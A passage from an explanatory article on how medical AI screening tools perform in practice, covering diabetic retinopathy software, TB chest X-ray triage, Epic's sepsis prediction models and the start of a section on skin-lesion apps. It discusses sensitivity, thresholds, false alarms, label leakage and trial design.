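The system missed fewer cases than the specialists did and raised no more false alarms. It therefore performed well in the same kind of clinic where Beede's team had found so many problems. Both findings can be true, because sensitivity and specificity measure how accurate a system's answers are, and many patients may still have to travel. The programme referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for reasons that included unusable images and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy. The researchers also left out people whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all.

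A specialist read every image after the software did, so the study did not test the software alone. In their commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that the expected advantages, such as better attendance and less work for graders, were "implied but unproven". They add that an accurate referral does little for a patient if the local health system has no specialist to see them.

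### Different products, same photographs

Google's results don't show how other companies' products perform. A team led by Aaron Lee of the University of Washington compared seven systems from five companies in *Multicenter, head-to-head, real-world validation study* (2021). The team ran them on 311,604 photographs from 23,724 US veterans whom the Veterans Affairs health systems in Seattle and Atlanta had screened between 2006 and 2018. None of the companies had tuned its software to these images.

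The systems' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% when measured against the veterans' original grades, so the weakest would have missed about half the patients with retinopathy and the best one in seven. On a smaller set that experts had regraded, most of the systems did no better than the programme's existing human graders. One detected only 74% of proliferative cases, significantly fewer than those graders did. The companies took part on condition that the paper did not name them, so clinics could not use the results to choose a product.

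*Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (International Centre for Eye Health, 2026) describes a test of four named products on 2,068 photographs from 689 people screened in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. Graders from the English screening programme supplied the reference diagnosis and found referable retinopathy in 379 of the 689 people.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 379 | False alarms, of 310 |
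|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medios AI/Remidio | 93.7% | 70.3% | 24 | 92 |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% | 31 | 84 |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% | 40 | 72 |
| Ophtai | 83.9% | 79.0% | 61 | 65 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the percentages.) The more sensitive a system was, the less specific it was. Much of the difference may therefore come from where each company set its threshold rather than from how well the software separates healthy eyes from diseased ones. A programme with few eye doctors might prefer Ophtai, with its 65 false alarms, and one that worries most about missed disease might prefer Medios. Three of the four systems found all 93 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous cases, and SELENA+ missed one.

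The spread in sensitivity was 10 percentage points in Tanzania and 35 among the veterans. This difference is not a reliable measure of how much the market has improved, because a company that expects a poor result has good reason to avoid a test that will publish its name. The study in Tanzania started with 26 systems and ended with four, partly because several developers declined to take part or did not reply.

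Photograph quality affected the results here too. When the researchers left out images that the human graders considered ungradable, the four sensitivities rose to between 91.2% and 96.6%. Poor photographs are also more common where there are few specialists. In a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*.

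### A result that no clinician checks

According to *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme*, the first AI device that the FDA authorised for autonomous use was for diabetic retinopathy. Its maker called it IDx-DR and later renamed it LumineticsCore. The company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, led the trial behind the authorisation. He and his colleagues published the trial in 2018 as *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

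The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after a short training course. The software first checked the quality of each image and prompted the operator to retake it if it was not good enough. If new attempts failed, staff used drops to widen the patient's pupils. The system returned a result for 819 (96%) of the 852 people who also had a reference diagnosis. A specialist reading centre made that diagnosis from more detailed images than the software had.

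The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Sánchez notes that it met the targets set in advance, with no specialist reading the images at the point of care. It recommends either referral to an eye care professional, if it detects more than mild retinopathy, or another screening in 12 months.

The FDA authorised the device in April 2018 only for patients who were at least 22 years old and had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one particular camera. People with symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters were to see an eye doctor instead. These limits help keep the patients and equipment similar to those in the trial, which reduces the risk of distribution shift. They also exclude the patients for whom a false negative would be most dangerous.

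A sensitivity of 87.2% means that the system misses about one in eight people who have the disease. Their main protection is the 12-month rule. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so someone missed this year has a fair chance of a correct result next year, while treatment can still help. But this works only if the person comes back, and many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye test.

### Does an immediate answer bring people to the eye doctor?

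Much of the case for these systems is their speed. A patient told immediately that something is wrong may be more likely to see a specialist than one who gets a phone call three weeks later. Researchers have tested this in several countries.

The cleanest test of faster results alone comes from Rwanda. The software graded everyone's photographs, and the researchers randomised 275 people it had flagged to get their results either immediately or three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those told later (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026, *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*). The difference was only just statistically significant.

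The delay was longer in Tanzania, and the gap in attendance was wider. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* describes a randomised trial, published in 2026, of 2,378 people in screening programmes across 24 hospitals. The AI group received an AI result and face-to-face counselling straight after the photograph. The standard group received their results and counselling by phone once a health worker had graded the images, which typically took two to four weeks according to the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. Among people with referable retinopathy, 35.9% of the AI group and 18.2% of the standard group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group.

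The eight-week limit probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. It ran from the day of screening, so a person who waited four weeks for a result had only four weeks left to act on it, and anyone who went in the ninth week counted as not attending. Still, patients in the AI group reached a doctor nearly four weeks sooner, which matters for some eyes. Nearly two-thirds of the AI group also did not attend within eight weeks. Patients who get an immediate result may still be unable to afford the bus fare or face a long queue at the eye clinic.

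An American trial, ACCESS, shows the largest effect, partly because of how the comparison was designed. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre. The AI group had an eye exam with Abràmoff's system during the visit, and all 81 completed it. The control group received education and a referral to an eye doctor, and 22% completed an exam within six months. The software benefited patients by saving them a separate appointment, but having a remote grader read the photographs could do the same.

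In the AI group, 25 young people had an abnormal result, and 16 of them (64%) went on to see an eye doctor. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the control group, but the 25 knew that a test had found something wrong, whereas the controls had only heard that they should have their eyes examined. None of the 18 controls who saw an eye doctor had the disease.

ACCESS also shows how many false alarms an autonomous system can raise when disease is uncommon. Measured against a retina specialist's review of the AI group's images, the system had an estimated sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 78.9%. It flagged 25 of 81 people, and by these estimates about 10 of the flags were correct and 15 were false. The FDA had not cleared the system for people aged 21 and under, and its specificity was lower than in Abràmoff's trial of adults.

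Evidence from routine care supports the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) includes a study of Johns Hopkins primary care clinics in 2021. At clinics with the autonomous system, 54.5% of patients with diabetes had their eyes screened that year, compared with 40.3% at the others. The clinics were not randomised, so those that took up the system may have been better organised to begin with.

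Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies and estimate that patients are 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral after AI screening, with a plausible range from 1.18 to 3.03. They rate the certainty as low. Some of the clinics also phoned patients to book appointments or sent text reminders, and the gains were largest where attendance had been worst. They note that a human grader in the clinic could also give an immediate result. The software lets a clinic do this without finding and paying a grader.

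The same review includes a Thai study of Google's system, published in 2025, in which clinics used the software and human graders in alternate weeks. Attendance was 89.1% with the software, but the review gives the comparison figure as 70.9% in one place and 77.3% in another, and describes the difference as not significant. It also lists 58.3% of the images as ungradable. Staff did not widen patients' pupils for the first three months of the study and began doing so in April. Because the study counted an ungradable image as a reason for referral, some of the patients who attended may have gone because of a bad photograph. Two American studies in the review counted referrals in the same way, and about a third of their images were ungradable. Higher attendance in such studies does not necessarily mean that doctors treated more disease.

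None of these trials measured whether patients kept their sight. Attendance at referral appointments is a closer proxy for that than accuracy, because patients have to see the eye doctor to benefit from a referral, but the doctor must also be able to offer treatment.

### Chest X-rays that decide who gets a sputum test

Tuberculosis (TB) is an infection that mostly affects the lungs and spreads through the air. A laboratory confirms it by finding the bacteria in sputum, the mucus a patient coughs up. Molecular tests do this within a couple of hours, but each one uses a costly cartridge, and some people cannot easily produce a sample. A programme that screens thousands of people therefore needs a cheaper way to choose whom to test.

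A chest X-ray can screen for TB because the disease usually leaves visible shadows in the lung. X-ray machines are now portable, but many of the countries with the most TB have few radiologists, so software reads the images instead. It gives each X-ray a score, often from 0 to 100, and the programme offers a sputum test to everyone who scores above its threshold. The decision to start treatment is based on the sputum test or a doctor's judgement, never on the score alone.

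In March 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a conditional recommendation that programmes may use such software in place of a human reader. The recommendation covers both screening, where staff look for TB among people who have not sought care, and triage, where patients have come with symptoms. It applies only to people aged 15 and over because WHO had too little evidence for younger children. WHO reviewed three products and concluded that their accuracy was similar to that of human readers, but it rated the evidence as of low certainty.

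AI screening for TB was easier to accept because it was held to the standard for a triage test. WHO asks that such a test catch at least 90% of TB cases and correctly clear at least 70% of people without the disease. That is good enough to decide who takes a better test, though it would be a poor standard for a final diagnosis.

*Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (Qin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) tested five products in Dhaka, Bangladesh, on X-rays from 23,954 people, all of whom also had a molecular sputum test. All five did better than Bangladeshi radiologists reading the same X-rays. With the threshold set to catch 90% of cases, two products met the target of clearing at least 70% of people without TB. qXR version 3 cleared 74.3% and CAD4TB version 7 cleared 72.9%, while the other three fell short. Any of the five could have halved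 the number of sputum tests and still caught more than 90% of cases.

In LungIMPACT, which also used qXR, patients whose X-rays were flagged sooner still had to wait for a CT scan. A TB programme that keeps a testing machine near the X-ray van can give flagged patients a test result much faster.

### One threshold, different lungs

The Dhaka figures are averages, and performance varied widely between patients. All five products did worse in people over 60 and in people with a history of TB. Old infections and other lung diseases leave scars that can look much like active TB.

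Kagujje, Kerkhoff and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of past TB in Zambia, in *The Performance of Computer-Aided Detection Digital Chest X-ray Reading Technologies for Triage of Active Tuberculosis*. They studied 1,884 people with symptoms and used one threshold for everyone, chosen to catch 90% of cases overall. The table shows the results for CAD4TB version 7.

| | No earlier TB | Earlier TB |
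|---|---|---|
| People | 1,432 | 452 |
| Had active TB | 16.9% | 12.4% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Specificity | 60.3% | 24.0% |
| Flagged people who had active TB | about 32% | about 14% |

The software caught TB about equally well in people who had had the disease before and people who had not. Among people without active TB, it flagged four in ten of those who had never had the disease and three in four of those who had, so it would have spared few people in the second group a sputum test. qXR version 3 performed similarly, with a specificity of 61.8% in people who had never had TB and 22.2% in people who had.

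In people with HIV, the danger is that the software misses cases of TB. HIV weakens the immune reaction that causes much of the shadowing on an X-ray, so a person with both infections can have active TB and a nearly clear X-ray. *Chest X-ray Analysis With Deep Learning-Based Software as a Triage Test for Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Tavaziva, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed X-rays from 3,727 people in four studies, 621 of whom had HIV. After adjustment for other differences, the sensitivity of CAD4TB version 6 and of qXR version 2 was about 13 percentage points lower in people with HIV than in those without. Lunit's product showed no clear difference. Sensitivity and specificity also varied between studies, even at the same threshold.

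These are older versions, and newer ones may do better. But no programme can assume that a threshold from Dhaka will suit a clinic in southern Africa, where many more patients have HIV.

WHO therefore advises programmes to set their own threshold, and in 2021 it published a toolkit for this with TDR, the tropical disease research programme it hosts. A screening programme X-rays a sample of its own patients and gives all of them a sputum test, whatever score the AI gives their X-ray. It can then calculate what share of TB cases each possible threshold would catch and how many sputum tests would be needed. A lower threshold catches more cases but requires more tests, so a programme with few tests may have to set a higher one and miss more cases.

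The difficult part is finding enough people with TB for the sample. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, a programme needs about 140 confirmed cases. That means testing over 900 people in a clinic like those in Dhaka, where about 15% of the people tested had TB, or about 14,000 in a community where 1% have it. A programme that wants separate thresholds for people with HIV or past TB needs a similar number of cases in each group. It may also have to repeat the study when the maker releases a new version of the software, because the same X-ray can get a different score.

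A separate threshold helps more for people with HIV than for people who have had TB. Lowering the threshold for people with HIV catches some of the missed cases but requires more sputum tests, and a programme that can afford it may test everyone with HIV. No threshold works well for people whose lungs are scarred from past TB, because the software cannot easily distinguish old damage from new. Raising the threshold would spare some of them a needless test but would also miss more active disease.

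### The people whom the software clears

A sputum test is in one respect a better check than a clinician's second look at the X-ray, because it detects bacteria and isn't influenced by the software's score. The clinician sees the same shadows the software analysed and may be swayed by its mark. A programme can avoid treating many healthy people even when most of the software's flags are wrong, provided that it tests everyone flagged.

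The confirmatory test for TB is also easy for the patient, who may need only to cough into a cup. In eye screening, the confirmatory test is an examination by a specialist the clinic doesn't have. This is why false alarms and rejected photographs were such a burden on the Thai patients, and why a specificity that would be acceptable in a TB programme can lead to more referrals than an eye service can handle.

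People the software wrongly clears get neither test. In Dhaka, about 150 of every 1,000 people screened had TB. At the threshold that catches 90% of them, qXR would flag about 350 people and clear about 650, of whom about 15 would have TB. They had come to a TB screening centre, many with a cough, and would go home with a negative result. An untreated person can infect the rest of the household, and TB programmes, unlike eye programmes, do not usually invite everyone back in a year. A clinician can still order a sputum test for a patient with worrying symptoms, but only if one is present and willing to overrule the score.

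Researchers know about these misses only because they checked everyone. Qin's team had a sputum result for each person. In the Thai accuracy study, specialists read every photograph. In an Australian study, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, two trained graders read all the images after the software had given its results, and the team phoned the people the software had wrongly cleared to advise them to see an optometrist or ophthalmologist. In routine use, nobody does the full check, because avoiding it is the reason for buying the software. The unread mammograms in the Córdoba trial pose the same problem.

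A programme can recover part of the protection by checking a random sample of the people it clears. Suppose 1% of them have the disease, and a new camera or a change in the patients doubles this to 2%. In a sample of 500, the programme would expect to find 5 missed cases before the change and 10 after it, a difference that could be due to chance. In a sample of 2,000, it would expect 20 and 40, a difference that is unlikely to arise by chance. The check would show that something had gone wrong, but it would help only the missed patients in the sample.

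Large programmes have begun to re-evaluate their AI systems after putting them into use. Aravind Eye Hospitals and Google have used Google's system to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, many of them far from an ophthalmologist. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) evaluates the system's accuracy after about that many screenings. According to the paper, a system that has passed its trials should still be checked because staff may change how they take photographs, cameras may drift out of adjustment, and the patients who come may change.

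## Sepsis alerts in different hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The condition contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals.

Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that link each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs are vague. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," the intensive-care doctor Tom Valley said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Hospitals already record patients' pulse, temperature and blood results, so software that monitors those records continuously might detect sepsis before staff do.

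TB software scores a person once, and the people it clears go home. Sepsis software rescores each hospital patient every 15 or 20 minutes, and patients it misses still get ordinary care from nurses and doctors. An alert therefore helps only if staff learn something new from it early enough to act.

### How a patient's record becomes a score

The most studied of these tools is a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted from Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records. Epic built the first version on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

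The first version is a logistic regression. It multiplies items from the patient's record, such as age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures, by fixed weights learned from past patients, then converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. A rising pulse or an abnormal blood test can raise the score at the next calculation. Staff get an alert when the score crosses the hospital's threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

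Some of these inputs describe the patient's body, including signs of illness such as a fast pulse. Others describe what clinicians have done, such as ordering antibiotics, which is a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection.

### One model, many hospitals

In 2021, Michigan researchers published the best-known test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

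The model's AUC was 0.63 (0.5 is chance), below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have to assess eight patients to find one case. If they reassessed patients every time the score was high, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would need 109 assessments per case, Healthcare Innovation reported.

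Even the correct alerts were often of little use, because the patient was already getting antibiotics. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had it and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so its model learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of the federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

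Michigan is a single large referral centre, but a later study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A likely reason is that very sick patients have abnormal pulses and blood results with or without sepsis. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these three features, because a hospital with many cancer patients will also tend to have more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses.

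The same pattern appears between departments of a single hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026), 95.1% of the clinical measurements studied were statistically linked to sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% were in intensive care. Lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, was the only measurement linked to sepsis in all nine departments.

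The model can also perform poorly in less specialised hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, with the same threshold of 6. About 31% of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 12% in Michigan. But the model's sensitivity was only 14.7% within a six-hour window around the sepsis.

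### Measuring a prediction before clinicians act

If antibiotics raise the score, a model can look accurate because its score reflects treatment doctors have already started, not because it gives them early warning. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020. They calculated the first Epic model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of its later scores.

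| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting sepsis care | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, which checks for bacteria in the blood. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. So for most of these patients, the second row still includes scores from after a doctor began to suspect sepsis.

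In the last row, 5% of the patients the alert flagged had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients in the study, so an alert carried almost no information. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

Another possible explanation is that any model does badly with only a few hours of data. Kamran and colleagues tested this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before the first order. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Sparse data therefore seems to explain much of the drop, and reliance on clinicians' orders seems to explain some of the rest.

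A hospital comparing products needs the results in the last row of the table, which researchers had not been measuring before this study. The results in the first row are impressive enough for marketing, but they are not the ones a hospital needs for this comparison.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Each hospital system can retrain the model on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

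*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. All four had retrained the model. To compare the sites fairly, the team set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
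|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One referral centre | One referral centre | Six, academic and community | One safety-net hospital |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

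A safety-net hospital treats many patients who cannot pay. The old model ran silently on the same patients. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and its positive predictive value was between 7% and 14%. The new model did better at every site.

It also did better at some sites than others, even after local retraining. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department, where many patients arrive with an infection caught at home. At the two referral centres, it more often began later in the stay, in patients who were already seriously ill. Dutta and colleagues saw the same difference within one health system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the new model's AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

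An AUC can also be high because many of the patients without sepsis are easy to identify. In the Massachusetts study, two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits after which the patient went home, and few of these patients had sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, whose doctors most need help.

MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four, but an alert there was less likely to be right than one in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right.

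The last row of the table affects how many sepsis cases the alert catches. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before a score could be used. These patients were nearly a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total. A hospital could raise that share by doing blood counts faster, without changing the software.

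The old version followed clinicians rather than warning them. When Wong and colleagues tested the new version using only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model was right, its typical lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites.

That is a real improvement, but clinicians were receiving the alerts during the study. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do both. An alert could therefore contribute to the diagnosis used to judge whether it was correct. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

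The Massachusetts study avoids the problem because clinicians never saw the scores. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, its AUC did not fall when the researchers excluded scores generated after culture or antibiotic orders, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores generated after the first lactate order. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model maintained its performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. The lactate result deserves more weight, because in the earlier Michigan study a lactate test was the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis in 47% of cases.

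No single laboratory test can confirm sepsis the way a sputum test can confirm TB, so a model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and counted 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, although the patients, hospital and software were the same. Differing definitions probably explain some of the disagreement between published studies of sepsis models.

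### Too many alerts

Staff who see many false alarms tend to stop responding even to correct alerts, a problem called alert fatigue. The new model still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases in Massachusetts, it flagged 21% of all encounters, and about one in nine of the flagged patients had sepsis. No threshold made more than half of the alerts correct.

The burden of alerts looks heavier when each score is evaluated separately. Most studies evaluate a model on each patient's highest score, but a nurse sees one score at a time and has to decide whether to act on it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), the new model had an AUC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per score, and its positive predictive value was 14.5% per patient and 4% per score. At the four sites Wong and colleagues studied, staff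 would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a period such as eight hours after the first. This greatly reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate. Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse check the patient at the bedside, or a team discuss the case, before anyone starts treatment. Either step protects patients from needless antibiotics but takes up some of the time the alert was meant to save.

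Trials may also overstate the benefit of alerts because of fatigue. If a trial randomises patients so that each doctor sees alerts for only half of them, the doctors will tire of the alerts more slowly than they would when using them for every patient. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of software that advises people, most of them medical. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the advice.

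### When clinicians respond

The most cited evidence that a sepsis alert saves lives comes from a 2022 study, led by Roy Adams, of a different tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and clinicians could confirm an alert if they agreed that the patient might have sepsis. The study analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

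Nobody randomised how quickly doctors confirmed the alerts. A patient with a fever and an obvious pneumonia gets a quick confirmation and also has a disease that doctors know how to treat. In a frail patient whose only sign is confusion, sepsis is harder to recognise and may be fatal more often, regardless of the software. A well-staffed ward may confirm alerts faster and also give better care in general. The bias could also make quick confirmation look less helpful than it is, since doctors hurry to the sickest patients. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the patients' records.

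The comparison is also limited because every patient in it had an alert. It shows how patients fared when clinicians responded quickly or slowly, but not how they would have fared without TREWS. A doctor who confirms an alert in ten minutes might have ordered antibiotics just as fast without one.

Before-and-after studies have a different weakness, because an alert can change which patients are counted as having sepsis. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of the first Epic model, led by J. Cull. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alert was introduced, but the study used billing codes to find the patients. An alert makes staff look for sepsis, so they diagnose milder cases. If a hospital has 100 deaths among 500 sepsis patients, its mortality is 20%. If staff also diagnose 200 mild cases, of whom 5 die, mortality falls to 15% although nobody's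 treatment has changed. Another study of the same model, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner.

Randomised trials are more reliable. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes two in emergency departments that measured the time to antibiotics. The first included 598 patients with sepsis. For patients in the alert group, the software flagged the record and notified a pharmacist. Their median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. They spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group.

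The second took place at a Thai hospital and involved 574 patients with sepsis. The model was very accurate, with an AUC of 0.93. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. The hospital was already treating patients quickly, so even an accurate alert could save little time.

The largest trial tested an alert based on simple rules rather than machine learning. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* sets out the design of SCREEN, which covered 45 wards in five hospitals. The alert ran on every ward from the start, but was hidden from staff. Every two months, the researchers made it visible on five more wards, chosen in random order. A team led by Yaseen Arabi published the results, covering about 60,000 patients, in *JAMA*. After adjustment,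 the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower when staff could see the alert. Staff who could see it also gave patients with alerts more lactate tests and fluids.

Trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) lists an early randomised trial led by David Shimabukuro, with lower mortality and shorter stays, and another led by Scott, with no material effect on sepsis outcomes. It also includes a non-randomised study led by Aaron Boussina in which mortality fell and staff completed more of the recommended steps of sepsis care.

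*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies with 19,580 patients, in which sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. Alerts and hospitals differ a great deal across such studies, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

### Tool, hospital or response

The accuracy of a sepsis alert depends at least as much on the hospital as on the tool. The old Epic model's AUC, measured the same way in four health systems, varied by 0.19 between them. The new version did better everywhere, so a hospital still using the old one has good reason to switch. But the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in one place and 37 in another, so a hospital can't rely on another's threshold.

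The response to an alert is the more likely explanation for differences in patients' survival. Alerts based on simple rules were associated with fewer deaths in SCREEN, while a model with an AUC of 0.93 saved four minutes in Thailand. The trial with the larger gain in speed sent its alert to a pharmacist as well as the treating team, but its delays were also longer to begin with. This evidence is indirect because the trials also differed in their software, patients and starting points. The 2026 evaluations of Epic's revised model don't help answer the question, because none measured whether patients did better.

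In a direct test, every ward would get the same alert at the same threshold, and randomly chosen wards would also have a nurse or pharmacist assigned to respond to it. Until someone runs such a trial, a hospital can learn a lot from its own records by counting how many patients with sepsis had an alert before anyone ordered a test or treatment, and measuring how soon after the alert they got antibiotics.

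## Skin-lesion tools in the hands of patients, family doctors and dermatologists

Software for suspicious moles works only after someone picks a mole and photographs it, unlike sepsis alerts, which run in the background. That person may be a worried patient, a family doctor or a nurse in a hospital clinic. Who takes the picture affects its quality, the chance that the mole is cancer and what happens if the software finds nothing wrong.

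The tools classify images of skin lesions, which include moles and other spots and growths. They are designed to detect three main cancers. Melanoma is the rarest but causes most skin cancer deaths, because it can spread to other organs. Squamous cell carcinoma spreads less often, and basal cell carcinoma, the most common, mainly damages the skin around it. Many tools also flag precancers such as actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin. Specialists examine lesions with a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light that shows detail an ordinary camera misses.

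| | Patient with a phone app | Family doctor with AI advice | Specialist pathway in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the lesion | The patient | The doctor, or a patient who asks about it | A family doctor, who refers it as suspicious |
| Usual picture | Phone camera | Phone camera or dermatoscope | Dermatoscope picture taken by trained staff |
| How common cancer is | Usually lowest | Usually in between | About 6% of urgent referrals |
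| After a reassuring result | The patient may do nothing | The doctor can still recheck or refer | The patient leaves the urgent pathway, sometimes after a dermatologist's check |

### Patients with a phone

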